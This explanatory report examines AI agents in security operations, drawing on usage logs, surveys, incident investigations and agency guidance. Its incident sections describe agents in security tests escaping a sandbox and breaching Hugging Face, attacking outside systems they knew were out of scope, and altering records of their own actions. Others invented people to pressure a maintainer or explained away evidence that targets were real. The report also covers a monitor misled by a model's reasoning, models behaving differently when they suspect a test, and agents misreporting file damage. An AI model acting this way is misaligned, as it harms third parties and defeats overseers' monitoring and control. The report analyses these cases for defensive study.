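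Skill at finding flaws does not make an agent stay within its scope either. If anything, it increases the risk, because an agent that can find a weakness in a university's network may also find one in its own sandbox. During testing, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox and broke into another company's systems, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*. An operator who uses such an agent should therefore restrict it more tightly than a less capable one, and test those restrictions separately from the quality of its findings.

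## What records of use and surveys show

Records of ordinary work show how much people hand over to these systems and how closely they watch them, outside the conditions that researchers choose for trials and competitions. Few such records come from security operations centers. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* that vendors increasingly market autonomous AI for security operations, while evidence of how practitioners use it remains limited. Two studies provide some of that evidence, one of a chatbot at a security company and one of an agent at a university.

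### What analysts asked a chatbot

The security company eSentire gave its analysts a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined the 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31 percent were about computer commands, typically what a particular command does. Another 22 percent were requests to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11 percent dealt with scripts and other code. Only about 4 percent were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

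Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and context, and prefer to decide for themselves. That is plausible, but the set-up also discouraged requests for verdicts. The chatbot couldn't search the company's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the facts that would settle a case. Analysts could also get a judgement without asking for one, because the chatbot often pointed out suspicious behaviour when it explained commands. The 4 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how far the chatbot's answers influenced analysts' decisions.

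Use was also uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, and 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that worked on the study, plans a follow-up with two years of data.

### An agent in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* covers 108 alerts that six analysts gave to an agent called the Companion between April and July 2026. The Companion chose its own searches and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It had read-only tools, so the analysts took every action themselves and filed the final report.

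Analysts kept at least part of the draft text on 91 percent of the alerts, but kept the verdict on only 67 percent and the recommendation on 69 percent. Whenever they rejected a recommendation, they replaced it with "no action". The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were about the same connection tool, which students commonly run on their own devices. The analysts knew students did this, but the Companion had no way to look it up.

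Analysts closed as harmless seven alerts that the Companion had called malicious. The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the agent and the other six matters of judgement. Judging by the published counts, analysts accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts.

Those 38 verdicts may all have been correct, or some may have been about attacks that nobody noticed. In Microsoft's trial, analysts missed 46 percent of the attacks that the agent had called harmless. The university's records don't show which is true, because nobody independently investigated the alerts again. Even if all 38 verdicts were right, the error rate for such verdicts could be as high as 7.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent, and may have picked the ones they expected it to handle well.

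The analysts had some doubts about the Companion. They used it on only three alerts in the first month, and one analyst insisted on repeating its searches by hand. Use rose after the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and reached 48 percent of the SOC's alerts over the last four weeks. Screenshots help guard against invented evidence because they show what a search returned, but they don't show whether the agent searched the right place. They would therefore not expose an agent that treats an empty search as a sign of safety.

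### How supervision of coding agents changes with experience

Coding agents have left much larger records. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 percent of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping, and the median lasted about 45 seconds.)

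Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but another 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, while more cautious users gave up earlier, so the difference between new and experienced users is weak evidence that any one person's trust grew.

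In one set of Anthropic's internal records, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The employees gave up some control as the agent improved, which is consistent with justified trust, but they worked for the company that makes it.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents, using Claude to classify them. About 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67 percent of calls) than on the simplest ones (87 percent), which may be because complex tasks have more steps to approve. Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the results later.

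### Why people keep approving

By August 2026, Anthropic had found that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if that many were reasonable. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence of carelessness, since most of them approved a plainly dangerous command. The figure for plans is also ambiguous. People may read a plan more carefully because it comes at a natural pause and describes the whole approach, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way.

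Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Only 48 percent of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit the change.

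The respondents did distinguish between requests. About 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent at requests they hadn't expected. Most were more willing to approve an action inside a sandbox, and 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These answers describe intentions, though, and people may not keep to them after dozens of prompts in a day.

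Anthropic interpreted the rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue. Both explanations fit the same logs. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by making the system worse. This test could distinguish the two explanations, because people who approve from habit would keep approving as before. After fifty approved account locks, a SOC should check whether those locks were right before giving software permanent permission to lock accounts.

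### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode. It used coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, taking only those from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

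The comparison covers only sessions that the safety system flagged, so it cannot establish that auto mode prevents more than half of serious harm. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, that 63 in each group involved serious harm, and that the system flagged all of those. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. The safety system might flag more auto mode sessions because the agent works for longer and takes more actions. The bias could also run the other way and hide a larger benefit.

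Users had also chosen their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. To measure the effect of auto mode, the company would have to assign similar sessions to each mode at random and look for harm in all of them, including those that its safety system didn't flag.

### Reports of damaged files

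*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of harm that AI agents have caused or could cause. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from pages where developers report software faults. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out weaknesses.

The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of the reports of harm or an attack that made its reaction clear. It acknowledged the damage in 21 percent and gave a false account in 11 percent. At least some of the loss was permanent in 40 percent of the cases where the outcome was known. In 42 percent of cases, damage spread beyond the project the agent was working on, for example to system files or personal documents.

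The researchers traced 168 reports at least partly to the model and 218 at least partly to the software around it, with many reports in both groups. In 56 cases the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the software had dropped the instruction when it condensed a long conversation, so a model better at following instructions would not have helped.

Nobody can tell from the reports how often agents damage files, because the number of sessions that passed without trouble is unknown. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor, another coding agent, in 37, but this doesn't show that Cursor is safer, since the two may differ in how many people use them and how readily those people report faults. The reports also overrepresent damage that people noticed. Users spotted the harm immediately in 83 percent of the cases where the timing was known, but someone who never discovers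 a missing file won't report it. This problem is worse in a SOC, because an agent that wrongly closes an alert leaves a tidy case record and no missing file that someone might notice.

### What security leaders say and what they delegate

Surveys of security leaders cover SOCs directly, but companies that sell AI for SOCs sponsor many of them. The latest comes from one such vendor, Dropzone. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 11 November that 39 percent of respondents used AI "in full production" for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting. The same share used it for "autonomous investigations". That phrase could describe either an agent that gathers evidence and waits for an analyst's decision or one that closes the case itself.

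These figures depend heavily on wording. Torq (2026), a security automation vendor, surveyed more than 450 leaders and found that 94 percent used AI in the SOC "in some capacity". *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) describes a survey of 250 leaders and practitioners for the vendor Prophet Security, in which 40 percent ran AI in their SOC and another 56 percent were evaluating or piloting it. Counting evaluations and pilots as use would raise the second survey's figure to 96 percent.

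The surveys all show leaders expressing more confidence in AI than their actions reflect. The table gives examples from Torq and two other security vendors, Strike48 (*The State of Agentic Security 2026*, 2026) and Darktrace (*Cybersecurity Operations*).

| Survey | Stated view | Reported practice or readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Torq | 97% are confident in AI for triage | 35% use it for triage |
| Torq | 92% are confident in AI for containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading | 37% use it for containment |
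| Strike48 (100 leaders) | 84% agree that agents should do first-level analysts' work | 22% are ready to automate basic first-level tasks |
| Darktrace | 89% say they have good visibility into the AI's reasoning | 14% let AI take some remediation actions without human approval |

In Darktrace's survey, 70 percent of respondents allowed AI to act only with human approval, but in Torq's, 72 percent said they were comfortable with autonomous AI handling incidents of up to medium severity. Saying so carries no risk, while a leader who actually removes the approval step has to answer for any accounts the AI locks by mistake.

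Vendors tend to treat this gap as a trust problem that better products will solve. In Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026), nine in ten leaders say they need to see how AI reaches its decisions before they trust it further. But 74 percent of Darktrace's respondents are limiting AI's autonomy until explainability improves, even though 89 percent claim they already have good visibility into its reasoning. If everyone answered both questions, at least 63 percent gave both answers. Waiting for better explanations may also be a mistake, since the planted errors in Microsoft's trial came with plausible ones. The gap could equally be sensible caution, because a belief that AI can contain an attack is a weaker reason to trust it than a record of it doing so correctly.

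Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They feared that as analysts delegated more, missed attacks would replace false alarms as the main danger. They were still very willing to adopt the technology, partly because competitive pressure left them few alternatives, so a SOC may adopt an agent that its own analysts do not trust.

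Respondents to Dropzone's survey reported that 55 percent of alerts are never investigated or validated, which is a better argument for delegation than any of the confidence figures. If that figure is roughly right, many alerts would get no investigation without an agent, so even an imperfect one that catches some of the attacks among them is an improvement. This supports having an agent search the neglected alerts, but not letting it close alerts that analysts would otherwise have examined, or lock accounts without approval.

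Developers seem to show the opposite gap between what they say and what they do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63 percent said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, yet Claude Code's records show that people approve nearly everything. The groups differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to predict an analyst's behaviour from a questionnaire.

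### What approval logs leave out

Suppose two SOCs each log 1,000 proposed account locks, and analysts approve 970 in both. In the first, 30 of the proposals are wrong and the analysts reject all 30. In the second, 100 are wrong and the analysts reject only 30 of them, so 70 employees lose access by mistake. The approval logs look identical, although only the first SOC has effective review. Telling them apart would require calling a random sample of the employees whose accounts were locked. A hundred calls would turn up no mistakes at the first SOC and about seven at the second.

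The records from coding agents are even harder to apply to security. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Developers can also check an agent's work far more easily than analysts can check a dismissed alert, so developers are more likely to adjust their habits to how well the agent performs.

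## What incident reports reveal

Logs and surveys of ordinary work rarely record an agent doing serious harm outside the organisation that runs it. In the summer of 2026, AI companies and a British government institute reported several such cases, in which models entered other people's systems during security tests. Most of the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, where an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag). In the cases described in most detail, the testers had switched off the filters that normally stop these models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability.

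### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a piece of software to find a flag. OpenAI tested several models on it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and instructed them to pursue advanced attacks. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal package store. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in that store, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

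The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance.

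Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out an independent investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately shared an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their scope (the systems and actions that the task authorised), but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

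In July, OpenAI said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could pass tasks they had concluded were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved.

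A SOC also gives its agent some unsolvable tasks, such as classifying an alert when the logs that would settle it no longer exist. An agent that must answer "harmless" or "malicious" has a reason to search for evidence where it isn't authorized to look. The operator can remove that reason by accepting "unresolved" as an answer.

The investigators also found small-scale alterations to the records of the agents' actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. They spent only six days in total at OpenAI, did not examine the later intrusion into the company's own systems, and let it redact non-public information. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they describe.

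### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs that turned up three incidents. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access but did not state which systems were in scope. A configuration error had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

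| Model | What led it to real systems | Harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | It took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | It reached several hundred rows of live data; one run deleted a user's account | In the most aggressive run, it lost access |
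| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan relied on a public software registry, which it treated as simulated | Fifteen outside systems installed its malicious package, and it entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | It broke into one outside system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Nobody was watching these runs live, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either. A later automated search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but the first search had also seemed complete.

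### The cases from the UK, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a capture-the-flag exercise on two simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them to leave real people alone. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on its maintainer.

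A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The setup lacked a limit on what the agents could do with their internet access, but no sandbox had failed.

Axios reports that Meta has also confirmed that one of its models broke into a real system during pre-release testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, which the newspaper called the first known breakout by Google's AI. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating all such incidents as one kind of failure. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he notes that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, that Anthropic's and Meta's tests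 were online by accident, and that AISI's was online by choice. He argues that in all these cases nobody was monitoring the agents properly.

### Three responses to a real target

On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment of its incidents. It focuses on the first three that the company found, in which the models responded very differently to signs that their targets were real.

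Mythos 5 explained away signs that it was acting on real systems. Early on, it wrote that uploading its package to the real registry would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then it decided that the internet around it was simulated. When outside security scanners installed the package, it described them as part of the exercise. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call from the run separately, and the copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1 percent that way. The model could recognise the evidence, but it seldom did once its plan depended on the evidence being fake.

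Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users. It assumed the company was in scope because the exercise network could reach it and the name matched. Anthropic paused the transcript and asked the model whether it had authorisation, and it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

A SOC's agent could make the same scope error while defending a network. Suppose it traces the phishing email to a web server, finds that the server accepts its connection, and starts collecting files as evidence. The SOC has no authority over that server, whether it belongs to the attacker or to another company the attacker broke into.

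The research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded it was a complete replica. Much later it recognised a company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic had presented this as the behaviour it most wanted to see.

### Rerunning a transcript with altered evidence

A transcript records what a model did but not why. To test possible reasons, Anthropic used a method it calls resampling:

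1. Researchers cut the transcript off just before an important decision.
2. They change one thing in it, such as adding a sign that the target is real.
3. The model continues from that point many times. In longer reruns, another model invents the results of its tool calls.
4. A grading model counts how often the harmful action still occurs, and the researchers compare that rate with the rate for the unedited transcript.

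This method separated two explanations for Opus 4.7's attack that the original run could not separate. If the model attacked because it doubted that the company was real, stronger evidence that the company was real should have stopped it. If it attacked because it thought it had permission, only evidence about permission should have mattered.

| Change to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Only read pages or data | Took more intrusive action | Total that continued |
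|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| An instruction that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about authorisation had a large effect, unlike evidence that the company was real, which had almost none. The model almost never looked for such evidence unprompted, and questions about site ownership or permission appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5 percent of reruns. An operator should therefore state the scope in the agent's instructions rather than rely on the agent to work it out. The published percentages fit 48 reruns of each version. If that is the number, the true rate after an explicit prohibition could still be as high as 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so software outside the model should enforce the scope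 as well.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the target was real made it write that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns, the same share as without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

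Reminders of scope also quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder was the last thing it read before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time when the same reminder came three steps earlier. The earlier reminder was still in the text, but the model's own recent activity outweighed it. A rule that a SOC writes at the start of a forty-step investigation may therefore have little influence by the end.

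The research model's decision to stop looks much less impressive after the reruns. Starting from the same point with the same evidence, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. When the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, it never did. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 300 actions 82 percent of the time. But if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

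Giving the model a working way to end the task made far more difference. In one version, the instructions allowed it to stop without penalty if the environment had broken, and it gave up within four steps of losing its target in every rerun.

These experiments have weaknesses. Each rerun begins with a long record of the model's earlier conduct, some of it harmful, which may lead the model to continue in the same way. The invented tool results may also look wrong to the model. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between versions than in any single percentage, because an error by the grading model would affect every version in much the same way.

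### Operational failure or misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. The models had been told that there was no internet, so they took real systems for simulated ones, arguably with reason. Anthropic also noted cautiously that the newest of the three models had behaved best.

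By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and found two kinds of misaligned behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It also tried to read the models' internal activity and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but it considers that evidence inconclusive on its own.

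The operational explanation still has strong support. Anthropic maintains that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The models kept to their assigned goal and did not try to hide what they did. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times and attacked an outside machine only after the exit command had failed, so a working command might well have prevented that incident.

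But faulty configuration can't explain why models behaved differently in the same situation. When Anthropic replayed the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the upload, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23 percent of the time. This ranking did not hold everywhere, and Opus 5 almost never declined when it took over from the research model. The UK case also weakens the July defence. Nobody had opened that internet connection by mistake. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but others overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

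Anthropic's training decisions are further evidence that the model mattered. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained to accept that some tasks are impossible. It released the version without this training, which employees found more usable. Anthropic now says leaving the training out was a mistake. In a later comparison, extra training of this kind lowered the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best.

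Both explanations are therefore partly right. The open connection made the attack possible, and the models carried it out. OpenAI similarly blamed its own incident on both habits the model had picked up in training and safeguards that were not running. A safeguard can also fail while it is running. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

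Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models were at fault. The company has signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. An existing METR paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based only on the company's August risk report, so it is not an independent check of the September findings.

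### Why testing before release gave no warning

Anthropic audits every model before release, but its audits did not predict behaviour this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved within its scope. In an ordinary exercise, an agent that tries everything it can reach finds the flag and harms nobody, so a reckless agent may get the same score as a careful one.

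The company has since built such a test. An automated auditor sets up a simulated internet and an exercise whose only solution is out of scope. It then counts the runs in which the model does something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent.

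Anthropic warns against reading these results as rates of misconduct in real use. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a deployed agent faces an impossible task with unclear permissions. In addition, the two later models did severe harm only after writing that their surroundings were fake, as they were in this test.

The figures don't show steady improvement from one model to the next either. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, did severe harm in 22 percent of runs on the new test, less often than the two later models. In a separate test of attempts to leave a sandbox during coding and data work, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model, but its own chart shows a rate of 59 percent for Mythos 5 and 70 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 made no attempts.

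A model's good behavior in a test may have two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

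If a model stays within its scope more often when it suspects a test, testing will understate how often it leaves that scope in real work. Suppose it leaves its scope in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the measured rate will be 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10, or about 1.4 percent. In real work, if it never suspected a test, the rate would be 10 percent, about seven times the measured rate.

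The 96 percent figure does not show that suspicion changed the model's behavior. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks somebody is judging its conduct, or worse if it thinks nothing around it is real, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. A SOC can reduce the problem by testing an agent on copies of the SOC's past cases, with real formats and realistic gaps in the logs, and by checking whether the agent's reasoning mentions a test.

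### From cases to rates

A single well-documented case is enough to disprove a guarantee. After the Opus 4.7 case, operators cannot assume that an agent will stop because it knows a system is real. The transcripts and reruns also show mechanisms that operators can design against, such as a missing exit or an unwritten scope.

The same reports contain very little information about how often such failures happen. The UK case comes closest to a measured rate, because AISI counted every run. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. If the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 in this exercise could be anywhere from about 10 to 36 percent, but they were not fully independent, because one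 agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Anthropic's July count gives a far lower rate, six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But a model could enter a real system only if its connection was open, and the 141,006 are all the runs in which Anthropic thought it might have been. If the connection had been open in only 60 of them, the rate among those would be 10 percent.

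Neither figure applies to ordinary use, where developers leave their safeguards on and few users ask for an attack. In a test OpenAI built after its incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic likewise considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A security agent's work falls between ordinary use and the conditions that produced those figures. Its task is defensive, but it handles attackers' material, may hold powerful credentials, and often works on cases that have no clear answer.

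An operator can measure the rate for its own agent by having the network block and record every attempt to reach a system not on the current case's list. The rate is the number of cases with such an attempt divided by the number of cases the agent handled. Because the network blocks the attempts, the operator can collect this evidence without waiting for an outsider to report a break-in.

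## What official guidance and outside assessors add

Few operators have measurements like these when they first decide what an agent may do, so many look to government cyber agencies for advice. That advice is expert judgement. It may draw on incidents that the agencies can't discuss, but outsiders can't check how much it does.

### Guidance from six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with five partners: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies sort the dangers into five kinds:

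- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances and contracts, and an attacker who takes over a minor connected tool inherits all of it.
- Design and configuration risks come from how people set the system up, for example if it checks the agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
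- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools, as when one agent invents a result and the next accepts it as fact.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent, tool or person caused a mistake.

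One wrong account lock could involve all five. The agent might hold credentials for accounts it never needed, under a permission that should have expired. Another agent might send it a false report, and it might lock one of those accounts to finish the case quickly. The logs might not show which of these problems caused the lock.

The agencies illustrate the risks with hypothetical scenarios and give no failure rates. Operators can use the list of risks to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how often failures occur.

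Their main recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They argue that methods for evaluating agents are still immature, with gaps that make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. They do not base the restriction on evidence that agents usually fail.

The restriction makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent ban. Taken literally, it would rule out much of what a SOC wants from an agent. The suspicious-email agent, for example, reads staff mail and login records, which are sensitive even if the agent changes nothing. The agencies also explain at length how to control agents in riskier work. They want a person to approve any action where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting important records, and they recommend deploying agents in phases, with access and autonomy increasing gradually.

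The agencies also insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. This is sound advice, because an agent that misjudges a case may also misjudge whether to ask. Their suggestion that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes is weaker. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to get the same questions wrong, so agreement between agents may add little protection.

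Finally, the agencies tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. An email agent should therefore quarantine phishing messages, even if deleting them would save storage and staff time. The expected-loss rule instead treats a dollar saved the same as a dollar of harm avoided. The agencies' priorities are sensible while an operator has little idea how often the agent is wrong, but following them strictly could cost more than it saves once the operator has measured this well.

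### Australian advice on cyber defence

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, also from May 2026, deals more directly with SOCs. It recommends that humans approve "high impact or state-changing actions" and that autonomous actions be narrow, preapproved and reversible.

These two recommendations seem to conflict over the account lock. The first calls for approval, because locking an account changes the state of a system. But a one-hour lock on an account that received the reported email could meet all three conditions of the second. The conflict disappears if a person can approve a whole class of actions in advance and the agent acts within that approval.

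The agency does not accept vendors' claims, demonstrations or limited testing as proof that a tool will work in a real environment. It tells operators to test tools on their own systems, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, and to rehearse how the team would carry on if the tool failed. It also suggests questions for vendors, such as what figures they have from operational use and how they prevent automation bias.

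On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to increase autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". Assurance here means evidence that a system will behave as intended. The agency's only new evidence was that incident, which gives good reason to distrust an untested sandbox but is weak evidence of how a defensive agent behaves in normal use. The agency did not specify how much assurance each increase requires.

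### The argument from attack speed

Caution also has a downside, which grows as attackers get faster. ReliaQuest, a vendor of security automation, puts the average time before an intruder moves to other systems at 18 minutes, and cites a ransomware case in which it took 6 minutes. At that average, the intruder who logged in at 9:20 in the suspicious-email case would have reached another system by 9:38, two minutes before the employee reported the email.

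An automatic alert at 9:20 would help only if somebody acted on it quickly. If the analyst on duty started ten minutes later and took ten minutes to review the proposed lock, approval would come at 9:40. Faster reviewers wouldn't solve the problem, because software can attack many accounts at once and does not stop at night. Thirty simultaneous intrusions would need five hours of ten-minute reviews. On this argument, requiring approval for every action can mean having no defence in the critical minutes of an attack.

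Under the expected-loss rule, requiring approval to isolate the payment server stopped being worthwhile once the average harm from waiting exceeded $390. If an attack that spreads costs $100,000, a delay that raises the chance of its spreading by 0.4 percentage points is enough to pass that threshold.

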